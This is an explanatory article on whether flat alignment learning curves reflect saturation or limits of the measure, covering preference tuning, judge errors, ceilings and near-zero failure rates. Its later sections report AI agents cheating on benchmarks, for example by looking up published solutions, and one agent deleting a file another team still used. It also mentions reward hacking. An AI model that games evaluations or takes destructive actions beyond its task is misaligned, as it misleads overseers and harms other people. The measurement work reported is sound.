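# Does a plateau in alignment learning curves reflect real saturation or a limit of the measure?

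## What an alignment learning curve plots and why it can go flat

An alignment learning curve plots how well a language model behaves, by some measure, against the amount of preference data or computing power used to train it. Preference data record which of two responses a person or another model preferred. These curves often climb steeply and then reach a plateau, where more data brings no detectable gain. The model's behaviour may have stopped improving, or it may still be improving in ways the measure doesn't capture. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for another hundred thousand preference labels, since they would be wasted if the behaviour has stopped improving but would still help if the measure is missing the gains.

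### Preference tuning

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text, which is not the same as answering a request well. Preference tuning, a later stage, closes some of that gap. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that most later methods modify or react against. OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Hired labellers first wrote example responses, and the model learned to imitate them. Labellers then ranked several model responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to score responses in line with those rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the first model, called the policy, so that its responses earned higher scores.

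The unit of data here is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with a label for the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, links such labels to scores. If response A has reward r_A and response B has reward r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% probability of being preferred. The probability for the higher-reward response is 73% with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2 and 98% with a gap of 4. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded labels more probable. The loss on each pair is −log sigmoid(r_w − r_l), where r_w is the reward for the response labeled as preferred and r_l is the reward for the other. With a gap of 2, the loss is 0.13 if the preferred response has the higher reward and 2.13 if it has the lower one.

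The formula uses only the differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to all of those rewards changes no prediction, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) shows that it also leaves the best policy unchanged. Rewards therefore have no natural zero, so average rewards from two separately trained reward models are comparable on one curve only if someone has put them on a common scale. The formula also assumes that each response has a single score that holds for everyone. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that real labels violate this assumption, because choices are sometimes circular (A over B, B over C, C over A) and annotators differ in what they want.

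The reinforcement-learning step maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets how strongly training penalises this difference. The penalty is used because the labels cover only a limited range of responses. Training too hard against an imperfect reward model can make true quality stall or fall while the modelled reward keeps rising, which is known as over-optimisation. Some researchers set a limit on the divergence, called the KL budget, instead of penalising it.

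This objective has an exact solution. For a prompt x, the best policy gives response y the probability

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the starting policy and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take a prompt with two equally likely responses, one of reward 1 and one of reward 0. At β = 1 the best policy produces the better response 73% of the time; at β = 0.25 it does so 98% of the time. With β = 1, then, the policy should keep producing the worse response on 27% of tries, however many labels went into the reward model. Its learning curve would level off there by design.

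Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation around. Solved for the reward, it becomes r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x), and since Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two responses to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

−log sigmoid( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes little compute because it needs no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy during training. Its drawback, according to Raheja and Pochhi, is that the usual form trains on a fixed set of preference pairs. If the good responses are missing from that set, nothing in training pushes the policy towards them.

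### The two axes

The horizontal axis may count labelled pairs, distinct prompts, responses sampled per prompt or training compute. All four are called "more data" or "scale", but they quickly diverge.

Pairs and prompts are the easiest to confuse. Labellers for InstructGPT ranked four to nine responses at a time, and K ranked responses contain K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt produced 6 to 36 pairs. The 33,000 prompts in the reward-model training set could therefore have produced anywhere from about 200,000 pairs to more than a million. Pairs from the same ranking contain much of the same information. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data.

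*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly released models, compares two ways of adding preference data. The developers took a public dataset with 64,000 prompts and four responses to each, and formed 64,000, then 180,000, then 383,000 pairs from the same responses. Average benchmark performance after DPO was about the same at the largest size as at the smallest, with slight declines on three of the benchmarks. When they added new prompts instead, several metrics improved noticeably. A chart labelled "preference data" could therefore show a plateau or a rising curve, depending on which kind of data was added. Distinct pairs can also differ in how much they help. In experiments on reasoning, *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports that DPO on the 5,000 pairs with the widest quality gap roughly matched DPO on the full 16,500.

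Samples per prompt is the number of responses the policy writes to each prompt during reinforcement learning, all of which the reward model scores. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tried 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 samples per prompt. Most of the gain came between 1 and 4, and on one general alignment benchmark 16 samples did markedly worse. Compute is the least specific of the four, because it rises with any of the others and with repeated passes over old data.

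The vertical axis varies as much. Some curves show the reward model's loss or accuracy on pairs held back from training. In an early example, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of summaries and found that each doubling of the data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, or a little over 3 points across the whole range. But a more accurate reward model does not necessarily produce a better policy. Other curves show a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge (a person or a language model) prefers the policy's response to a fixed opponent's. Benchmark scores count correct or acceptable answers. Failure rates count bad ones, so lower is better. InstructGPT, for example, made up facts on 21% of a set of tasks that required it to stick to a given text, against 41% for GPT-3, the model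 it started from. All of these measures are proxies for latent quality, the true quality of the responses, which nobody observes directly.

### Four explanations of a flat stretch

**Behavioural saturation** occurs when more data of the same kind no longer improves the behaviour itself. Different data may still improve it. For example, a policy may have learned everything it can about 64,000 prompts from comparisons between four stock responses and still have plenty to learn from other prompts.

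Under **a limit of the measure**, latent quality keeps rising but the score does not. Scores may bunch up near the highest value the measure can give (a ceiling effect), or a failure rate may be so close to zero that a further fall is undetectable (a floor effect). The judge may also be unable to tell a good response from a better one. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses "saturation" to describe a benchmark whose top models have become statistically indistinguishable near its ceiling. A benchmark can be saturated in this sense while the models' behaviour is still improving.

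In **a stalled training process**, the model doesn't learn everything the data contain. Hou and colleagues found signs of this in policy training, where performance rose sharply at first but additional data then brought only marginal gains, although the training reward kept climbing. They also found that best-of-N selection, in which the policy writes N responses and the reward model picks one, improved results on reasoning tasks considerably more than training with N samples per prompt did. The policy could therefore produce better responses and the reward model could find them, but training captured only part of the benefit. The paper leaves open whether the reward model's errors or the optimisation method set the limit. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats reward hacking, where the policy finds responses that score well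 without being good, as one bottleneck. It addresses this by checking responses against known answers and choosing prompts that are harder for the model to learn from.

The KL budget can flatten the curve even when nothing is malfunctioning. In the theoretical model in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. If we take that rough form literally, a budget of K = 10 becomes the limit once log M passes 10, at about 22,000 comparisons. More comparisons then bring no further gain until someone raises the budget.

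**Growth can be too slow or noisy to detect** when the budget does not bind. The same formula then gives a gain that follows √log M, which rises without limit but ever more slowly. Aouad and colleagues tested this with a large reward model standing in for human labellers. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used them for best-of-N selection. A curve of the form a + b√log M explained 99% of the variation for their smallest model with noise-free labels. On that curve, 77% of the total gain arrives by 60,000 comparisons, a fifth of the way along a linear axis. The remaining four-fifths looks nearly flat, although the gain is still rising. The experiment used neither human labels nor actual policy training, so it shows that growth of this shape can occur but not how common it is.

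Noise makes slow growth even harder to see. A win rate near 50%, measured on 500 prompts, has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so a true gain of one point can't be reliably distinguished from noise. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives figures from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers. Detecting a preference margin of 0.133 with 90% probability takes 186 judgements, a margin of 0.093 takes 385, and separating nearly tied models takes thousands.

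### What "converged" can mean

People often conclude from a plateau that the model's behaviour has converged. This could mean that the expected quality of its responses has stopped changing, or that the responses themselves have.

Let q(x,y) be the latent quality of response y to prompt x, and let π_n be the policy after training on n pairs. Expected quality is the average of q over prompts and over responses drawn from π_n, and it has converged if it stops changing as n grows. The response distribution has converged if the probabilities π_n(y|x) stop changing. This is a much stronger condition, because a fixed distribution has a fixed expected quality, but expected quality can hold steady while the responses keep changing. Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, one brief and one detailed. If training moves the policy from giving the brief one 10% of the time to 90%, expected quality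 stays the same. It also stays the same if the policy gets better at medical questions and worse at legal ones by the same amount, even though users would notice the difference.

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on up to 15 million preference pairs from an internet forum and used them to choose among 256 responses from a fixed language model. With the largest reward model, the score on one benchmark was best at 0.6 million pairs, but the chosen responses kept getting shorter as training continued.

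The KL divergence between two saved versions of a policy limits how much their expected quality can differ. If quality runs from 0 to 10 and the divergence is 0.02 on every prompt, Pinsker's inequality caps the difference in expected quality at 1 point. The bound is loose, but it does not depend on any judge.

A response distribution can stop changing without being good. If the reward model, the starting policy and β are fixed, the exact solution above is fixed too, and a policy can reach it and stay there. A reward model trained on more labels would give a different solution. Without a KL penalty, the solution puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response for each prompt, and a policy that has collapsed onto that response is stable even if the reward model was wrong about it.

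### Why one flat curve cannot decide

The measured score is S(n) = h(Q(n)) + noise, where Q(n) is expected quality after n pairs and h is the function by which the measure turns quality into a score. The slope of the curve is then h′(Q) × Q′(n). A ceiling effect brings h′ close to zero, while behavioural saturation or a stalled training process brings Q′ close to zero. With slow growth, neither factor is zero, but their product is smaller than the noise. The curve shows only the product, so a gain of 0.1 points per doubling of data could come from a full point of real improvement on a measure that registers a tenth of it, or from a tenth of a point on a measure that registers all of it. Adding more points to the same curve gives a more precise estimate of the product but doesn't separate its factors.

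Separating the explanations requires changing one part of the set-up while keeping the rest fixed. The table gives the result expected for each explanation if it alone were true.

| Explanation | Change the measure | Change the training process | Add much more data of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural saturation | Still flat on a harder or more precise measure | Still flat | Still flat |
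| Limit of the measure | Rises on a measure with room left | Old score stays flat even if quality improves | Old score stays flat |
| Stalled training process | Still flat | Rises again | Flat until the process changes |
| Slow or noisy growth | Small rise appears with enough prompts and judgements | Level may shift; slow growth continues | Small rise, visible over a tenfold increase or more |

Behavioural saturation is harder to confirm than the explanations in the other rows, because it predicts no change anywhere. The evidence for it is a set of failed attempts to move the curve, and is only as good as those attempts. Trying one other benchmark and one other value of β does not rule out much. A plateau can also have several causes at once, such as a tight KL budget that prevents further gains and a judge that could not have detected them.

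The experiments in *Tulu 3* are only a partial set of checks, but they narrow down why the curve went flat. Using six times as many pairs from the same prompts left the average flat, while new prompts raised several metrics under the same kind of training. A benchmark ceiling or a completely stuck training process is therefore unlikely, and saturation on those particular prompts and responses is the most natural reading. However, a gain too small for the benchmarks to detect would have produced the same flat line.

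## Working out the highest score a measure can give

Many measures can't reach 100% however good the responses become, so a win rate that levels off at 84% may already be close to the highest score possible. Estimating that maximum takes some arithmetic and a rough idea of how often the labels are wrong. It needs no further training, so it makes sense to do it early.

### Ceiling effects

The idea comes from psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and attitudes. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, attribute ceiling effects to scales that are too easy. Anyone whose true score lies above the scale's maximum gets the maximum, so the scores don't show how those people differ.

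Suppose a judge grades responses out of 10, but their true quality can exceed 10 and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. If the true average rises from 8 to 10 and then to 12, the average grade rises from 7.8 to 9.2 and then to 9.8. Two equal improvements in quality therefore raise the average grade by 1.4 points and then by 0.6.

Wang and Li distinguish a ceiling from a performance asymptote, which is the best that the people tested can do. Scores pile up at one value in both cases, but at an asymptote that value reflects true performance. The standard correction for a ceiling, the Tobit model, treats a top score as a minimum for the true value and infers the hidden part of the distribution from the visible part. The model assumes a shape for the distribution, usually a bell curve, and the fewer scores remain below the ceiling, the more the result depends on the assumed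 shape.

A measure's ceiling can make a curve look flat while the people being measured are still improving. Boerrigter, Geelen and colleagues (2022), in *Extended mobility scale (AMEXO) for assessing mobilization and setting goals*, studied an eight-level scale of how much patients moved after gastrointestinal and cancer surgery. Its top level was walking about 75 metres or more. On the first day after surgery, 45% of patients already had the top score, well above the researchers' 15% threshold for a ceiling effect. They added four levels, up to about 1,125 metres, and used the longer scale with a later group of 238 patients. In that group, the share walking at least 75 metres rose from 76% on the second day to 79% on the third, which would have looked like a plateau on the old scale. But the share walking at least 450 metres rose from 19% to 33%. Many of the later scores were missing and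 the researchers filled them in statistically, so these percentages are approximate.

### Win rates near 100%

Win rates are bounded in the same way. In a hypothetical example, a policy gains 1 logit of quality over a fixed opponent with every tenfold increase in preference data. The logit of a win rate w is log(w/(1 − w)), which equals the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula. The table shows five checkpoints (saved versions) of the policy.

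| Preference data | Latent quality (logits) | True win rate | Win rate reported by a judge with 15% errors | Same judge, against the previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | – |
| 10× | 1 | 73.1% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| 100× | 2 | 88.1% | 76.7% | 66.2% |
| 1,000× | 3 | 95.3% | 81.7% | 66.2% |
| 10,000× | 4 | 98.2% | 83.7% | 66.2% |

The first tenfold increase adds 23 points to the true win rate and the fourth adds 3, although the policy improves by the same amount each time. With 500 prompts, a perfect judge could still detect the fourth gain, because its standard error is 1.1 points. A fifth tenfold increase would add only 1.1 points, with a standard error of 0.7, and that gain would be easy to miss.

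### Wrong labels

Now suppose the judge picks the wrong winner on a random 15% of prompts. The policy gets credit for 85% of its true wins and for 15% of its true losses:

reported win rate = 0.85w + 0.15(1 − w) = 0.15 + 0.7w

Even a policy that always deserves to win scores only 85%. The reported steps in the example are 16.2, 10.5, 5.0 and 2.1 points, so steady growth looks like a plateau just below 85%. With 500 prompts, the last step has a standard error of 2.4 points, so it is well within sampling noise. The judge's errors shrink this step by 30% and roughly double its noise, because verdicts vary more at a win rate around 84% than around 98%.

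Someone who knows the error rate can recover the true win rate by subtracting 0.15 from the reported rate and dividing by 0.7, and then take the logit. On average this straightens the curve, but it amplifies the noise as much as the signal. The standard error of the recovered quality grows from 0.13 logits at the first checkpoint to about 1.3 logits at the last, which is more than the step the evaluation is supposed to detect. At the last checkpoint, a reported rate one standard error too low (82.1%) converts to 3.1 logits, while a rate one standard error too high (85.4%) converts to a win rate above 100%, which has no logit. About a quarter of repeat evaluations would report 85% or more and could not be converted to logits. Fitting a smooth curve to the reported scores has the same problem.

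Random errors are easier to handle than systematic ones, such as those of a judge that consistently favours longer responses. Systematic errors don't average out, and they need separate tests.

### How often people disagree

An error rate of 15% is not especially pessimistic. Two judges who each make independent mistakes 15% of the time agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time. People comparing model responses often agree less than that.

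In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early preference-tuning project, the researchers agreed with each other on about 60% of choices between four responses, where guessing would give 25%. For *UltraFeedback* (2023), a dataset of AI-generated preference labels, three people each judged 400 pairs as a win, tie or loss. GPT-4, which supplied the labels, matched an individual annotator 59.7% of the time, and the annotators matched each other at similar rates. Guessing would give 33%. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because agreement is harder when there are more options or when ties are allowed.

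In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes behind two widely used preference datasets. In MultiPref, where four people judged each of 10,000 pairs, annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of pairs, not counting cases with only ties or slight preferences. In HelpSteer2 the figure was 24%. The researchers checked samples of these disagreements by hand and attributed most to ambiguous prompts or differing tastes in length, format and complexity. They found factual or other errors in only a minority.

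A model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other, so the common practice of treating their agreement rate as the highest possible accuracy sets the ceiling too low. If 80% of people prefer response A, two people chosen at random agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but a model that always picks A matches a random person 80% of the time. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the same effect in simulations. They generated labels from two noisy annotators and trained a simple classifier on them. Its average F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) was 0.67 against the annotators, who scored 0.58 against each other. The classifier had learned the pattern the annotators shared without reproducing their random errors. It lost this advantage when the researchers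 withheld enough of the information the annotators were using.

A language-model judge can agree with people about as well as they agree with each other. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and a model judge scored the same 168 images. Pairs of people gave identical scores 57.6% of the time. On a measure that corrects for chance, the judge's agreement with individual annotators ranged from 0.53 to 0.58, while the annotators' agreement with each other averaged 0.53. Replacing the judge with another person would therefore not have raised the ceiling.

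*TripScore* (2025), a study of AI travel planning, gives a formula for getting from agreement to a ceiling. If each annotator gives the right one of K answers with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong one at random, then

agreement = r² + (1 − r)²/(K − 1)

Annotators in that study agreed 71.7% of the time when choosing among three options, which gives r ≈ 0.84. A perfect evaluator would therefore match a typical annotator on about 84% of items. The automatic evaluator matched annotators on 60.3%, which corresponds to 68.9% agreement with the presumed truth. Label errors also cap a reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs. If 15% of the labels are wrong at random, a reward model that always identifies the better response scores 85%.

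The formula works only if there is a right answer, and on matters of taste there may be none. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) divides the shortfall from perfect reliability into a part that more context would remove and a part that nothing would remove. If a prompt omits that the user wants a short answer, adding this raises the highest possible score, but more context doesn't help when readers simply differ over which of two poems is better. The part that context would remove can be large. Rewriting the annotation instructions for *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images and text, raised the share of comparisons without disagreement from 63% to 75%.

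It is also easy to miscalculate the ceiling by using the same votes to set it and to score the model. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this by splitting each item's annotators into two groups, one for estimating the ceiling and one for scoring. It then treats a model score clearly above the ceiling as a warning of leaked test labels or a bad estimate, never as proof of superhuman performance. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated graphics, gives 74.1% as a typical rater's accuracy and similarly treats anything above 78% as suspect. However, its formula includes each rater's own vote in the majority they have to match, so it gives 60% on a 3–2 split. If each rater were compared only with the other four, the three in the majority would face a 2–2 tie and the two in the minority would disagree with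 a 3–1 majority. The figure should therefore be 30%, counting ties as half.

A learning curve's ceiling depends on the judge's error rate for comparisons near the top of the curve. The worked example assumes a 15% error rate for every comparison, but a judge who makes 15% errors overall may make only 3% when one response is plainly better. The ceiling against a weak opponent would then be near 97%. When raters grade responses one at a time, the error rate can instead be higher near the top. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), pairs of Korean annotators scored responses from 1 to 5. They gave identical scores 52.2% of the time, and agreed most on the worst responses and least on the best.

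### Changing the opponent

The opponent is the easiest part of a win rate to change. If training works, a fixed opponent that is evenly matched with the first checkpoint will be far too weak for the last one, and most of its losses then won't help show which checkpoint is better.

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a ranking of models depends on the anchor, the fixed opponent that the other models are compared with. The researchers ran about 850,000 comparisons between 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark in which a model judge compares responses. They used each model in turn as the anchor and checked the resulting ranking against one based on every possible pairing. The choice of anchor mattered about as much as the choice of judge, and the strongest and weakest models made the worst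 anchors. The rank correlation was 0.96 with the best anchor and 0.82 with OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set. On roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts could not separate the other models when o3 was the anchor.

Showing that one model beats another on 55% of the prompts where their results differ requires 617 such prompts. With o3 as the anchor, two models' results differed on only 45% of prompts, so the comparison would need 1,372 prompts in total, nearly twice as many as the benchmark has. Even with the most informative anchor, results differed on only 61% of prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore advise comparing models directly when there are no more than three or when one is a natural baseline.

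The previous checkpoint is a natural baseline for each new one. In the worked example, every checkpoint is 1 logit better than the one before, so its true win rate over its predecessor is 73.1%, and the error-prone judge measures 66.2%. On 500 prompts, that is about seven standard errors above 50%. Detecting the last step reliably (with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level) would take about 5,300 prompts per checkpoint against the fixed opponent, but about 75 against the previous checkpoint. In a plot of these win rates over the previous checkpoint, a flat line at 66% means steady improvement, while saturation would put the line at 50%.

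Adding up the four direct comparisons puts the last checkpoint 4 logits above the first, with a standard error of 0.3 instead of 1.3. This assumes that the gaps add up. Model judges sometimes make circular choices on a given prompt, though Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect this to matter less in averages over hundreds of prompts. Comparing checkpoints two steps apart would test the assumption. If it holds, the judge should pick the later checkpoint's response about 77% of the time. Improvements that are actually small remain hard to detect by direct comparison. If each tenfold increase added only 0.1 logits, the judge would pick the later checkpoint's response 51.7% of the time, and detecting that difference would take about 6,400 prompts.

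### Saturation and stagnation

The ceilings discussed so far come from a model of how the measure works. Akhtar and colleagues instead try to detect saturation from published scores alone. They distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models are statistically indistinguishable, whether or not they are near the ceiling. Stagnation can have many causes, including noisy evaluation and weaknesses that current models share, and better models may end it.

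Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

SE(s) = √( s(1 − s)/n_eff )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )

saturation index = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between the two scores divided by the gap's standard error. An index near 1 means the gap is much smaller than its standard error, and values of 0.7 or more count as high. Of the 60 language-model benchmarks in the study, 29 reached that level, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

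Unusually, Akhtar and colleagues set n_eff, the effective number of test items, to the square root of the actual number. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the full count, the largest benchmarks would have such small standard errors that they would hardly ever look saturated. The choice can greatly change the index. If the top and fifth scores on 805 items are 95% and 92%, then with n_eff = √805 ≈ 28, the standard error of the gap is 6.5 points, R is 0.46 and the index is 0.81, which counts as high. With all 805 items, the standard error is 1.2 points, R is 2.4 and the index is about 0.003, the lowest category, even though the scores are the same. The gap between the two models would then be statistically significant in an ordinary test.

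When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full item count, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same category. The index is therefore reasonable for ranking benchmarks by how tightly their top scores bunch together. The count of 29 depends heavily on the square root, so it is weak evidence that half of all benchmarks have run out of room. The square root also isn't an estimate of real sampling noise, so someone studying their own learning curve should use the actual number of prompts, or a larger standard error if the prompts are near-duplicates of each other. The index was designed for accuracy-like scores, and Akhtar and colleagues note that judge-based evaluations need their own estimates of variance.

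The other difficulty is that the index uses the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the top models are near the ceiling by definition. Five models that all score about 40% can get the same index as five that all score about 98%. In practice the index measures stagnation, and deciding whether a benchmark is saturated takes outside information such as the label error rate. Akhtar and colleagues give the example of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for fixing bugs in real software, where OpenAI found that many frequently failed tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. Scores on it could level off well below 100% without the models having reached any limit of their own.

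When Majumdar applied the index to different kinds of task, the highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had near-perfect top scores, while most writing benchmarks were highly saturated with top scores well below the maximum. Majumdar takes this as a sign that disagreement over taste lowers the highest achievable score for writing. That is plausible, but models with similar weaknesses, or a noisy judge, would produce the same pattern.

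### Raising the ceiling

More prompts reduce the noise but do not raise the ceiling, and the number needed grows quickly. In the worked example, measuring the step from 3 to 4 logits against the fixed opponent takes about 5,300 prompts per checkpoint, and measuring the step from 4 to 5 would take about 34,000. Akhtar and colleagues found less saturation on benchmarks with more items, but the item count is part of the index's formula, which would produce some of that relationship on its own.

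Better labels raise the highest win rate the measure can report. Taking the majority of three verdicts cuts a 15% error rate to 6% if their errors are independent, which raises the maximum from 85% to 94%. Independence is unlikely if all three verdicts come from the same model. Even with independent errors, the last step in the example becomes 2.6 points, with a standard error of 1.8 on 500 prompts, which is better but still not a clear result. Where people disagree because of taste, extra votes only measure the split more precisely.

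Harder items help for the same reason as the extra levels on the hospital scale. Akhtar and colleagues recommend adding them, refreshing benchmarks regularly, and reporting results separately for different skills, since an average can hide a group of items that still has room for higher scores. Keeping test items secret is a less reliable remedy. The private benchmarks in their sample were about as saturated as the public ones, though only four were private.

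Item response models, a standard tool in educational testing, measure how much information each test item provides about ability. In the simplest version, a model of ability θ succeeds on an item of difficulty b with probability p = sigmoid(θ − b), and the item provides information about θ in proportion to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 for an item the model gets right half the time and 0.018 for one it gets right 98.2% of the time, so about 14 of the easy items provide as much information as one well-matched item. Adaptive tests therefore choose items whose difficulty is close to the ability of the model being tested. The reported win rate in the worked example, 0.15 + 0.7 × sigmoid(quality), has the form of a more elaborate item response model with a floor of 15% and a ceiling of 85%. Including those limits in the item response model prevents a ceiling from being mistaken for a lack of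 ability, but it doesn't make scores near the ceiling more informative.

Reweighting existing items is another option. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) used results from more than 4,000 models to learn which benchmark questions best predict preferences between models. For models with at least 70 billion parameters, reweighting raised the share of pairs ranked correctly for helpfulness from 54% to 78%. The preferences came from reward models rather than people, and the straightforward version of the method needed around 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. One training run produces far fewer checkpoints, so the weights would have to come from other models. If two checkpoints both get every item right, no weighting will separate them, and telling them apart requires harder items or a direct comparison.

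## Measuring harmful behaviour when its rate is near zero

Safety evaluations usually count failures, so good training pushes the score towards zero, where it has little room to fall further. This is a floor effect, the counterpart of a ceiling effect. Suppose training cuts the share of prompts that get a harmful response from 10% to 1%, then to 0.1%, then to 0.01%. On a chart 10 centimetres tall with a linear axis from 0 to 10%, the line drops by 9 centimetres, then by 9 millimetres, then by less than 1 millimetre, so the last two tenfold improvements look like a plateau.

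Small changes in a near-zero failure rate still matter because models answer so many requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If a model received a billion queries a day and one in a thousand resembled the test prompts, a fall in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would cut harmful responses from 1,000 a day to 100.

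### What a clean result rules out

If a policy fails on a share p of prompts, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A clean result on 500 prompts still allows a failure rate of 0.6%, and lowering the bound to 0.01% takes 30,000 clean prompts. A policy that fails 0.3% of the time passes all 500 prompts in 22% of evaluations. Two successive checkpoints could therefore both show zero failures even if the failure rate fell a hundredfold between them.

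The prompts also have to be independent. If 500 prompts come from 50 templates, and all the prompts from one template pass or fail together, the evaluation has only 50 independent trials and the bound is about 6%.

Comparing two models takes more data than bounding one. To detect a difference between failure rates p₁ and p₂ with 80% probability at the 5% significance level, the usual normal approximation gives

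n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

prompts per model. Distinguishing 1% from 0.1% takes about 1,060 prompts, and distinguishing 0.1% from 0.01% takes about 10,600. Each further tenfold improvement needs ten times as many prompts to confirm as the one before.

The approximation is rough at these rates, but the formula still gives the right order of magnitude. With 1,000 prompts, the worse model averages ten failures and the better one averages one. A count that averages one is zero 37% of the time, so it doesn't follow a bell curve. Fisher's exact test, which doesn't use the approximation, detects the difference about 75% of the time with 1,000 prompts and needs about 1,100 to reach 80%.

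All of this assumes that the evaluators notice the failures. A judge that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless responses keeps the measured rate from falling below 0.5%, however harmless the policy becomes, though people can fix this by rereading the flagged responses. Missed failures are harder to find because nobody has a reason to reread those responses. For example, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) notes that an earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from one cybersecurity benchmark. Kouremetis audited 1,518 runs by 22 models individually. When the models weren't instructed not to cheat, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up published solutions. The two figures cover different runs and have different denominators, but a hundredfold gap is a good reason to check how thoroughly evaluators looked for failures before trusting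 a low rate.

Only one of the 22 models never cheated under those conditions. With 23 tasks per model, its true cheating rate could still be as high as about 12% by the rule of three.

### How close current models are to the floor

The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using. The last column of the table, calculated with the formula above, gives the number of independent runs needed for each version of a model to detect that the newer version cheats half as often as the older one.

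| Model | Runs with cheating | Runs per version to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 5,800 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 4,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each | 1,100 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 550 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 210 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 35 |

The two OpenAI models score close to zero on this test, while the models at the bottom of the table score far above it. A developer could detect an improvement in Gemini 3.8 Flash with a few dozen runs, but would need thousands to detect the same proportional improvement in GPT-6.2 Astra. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated in a fifth of the runs on one scenario and never on the others would score 0.8%. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The order of neighbouring models is therefore uncertain, but there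 is a clear gap between the top and bottom of the table.

A model's rate can be near zero for one behaviour and well above zero for another. GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against helping with biological weapons failed on 2.9% of single attempts, over three times its cheating rate.

### Getting a signal above the floor

The easiest remedy is to plot failure rates on a logarithmic axis, where every tenfold improvement takes up the same height. A logarithmic axis has no zero, so a test with no failures has to be plotted as an upper bound, such as "below 0.6%". The plot also needs error bars, because the logarithmic scale magnifies noise as well as progress. For example, one failure in 1,000 prompts has a 95% confidence interval from 0.003% to 0.56%.

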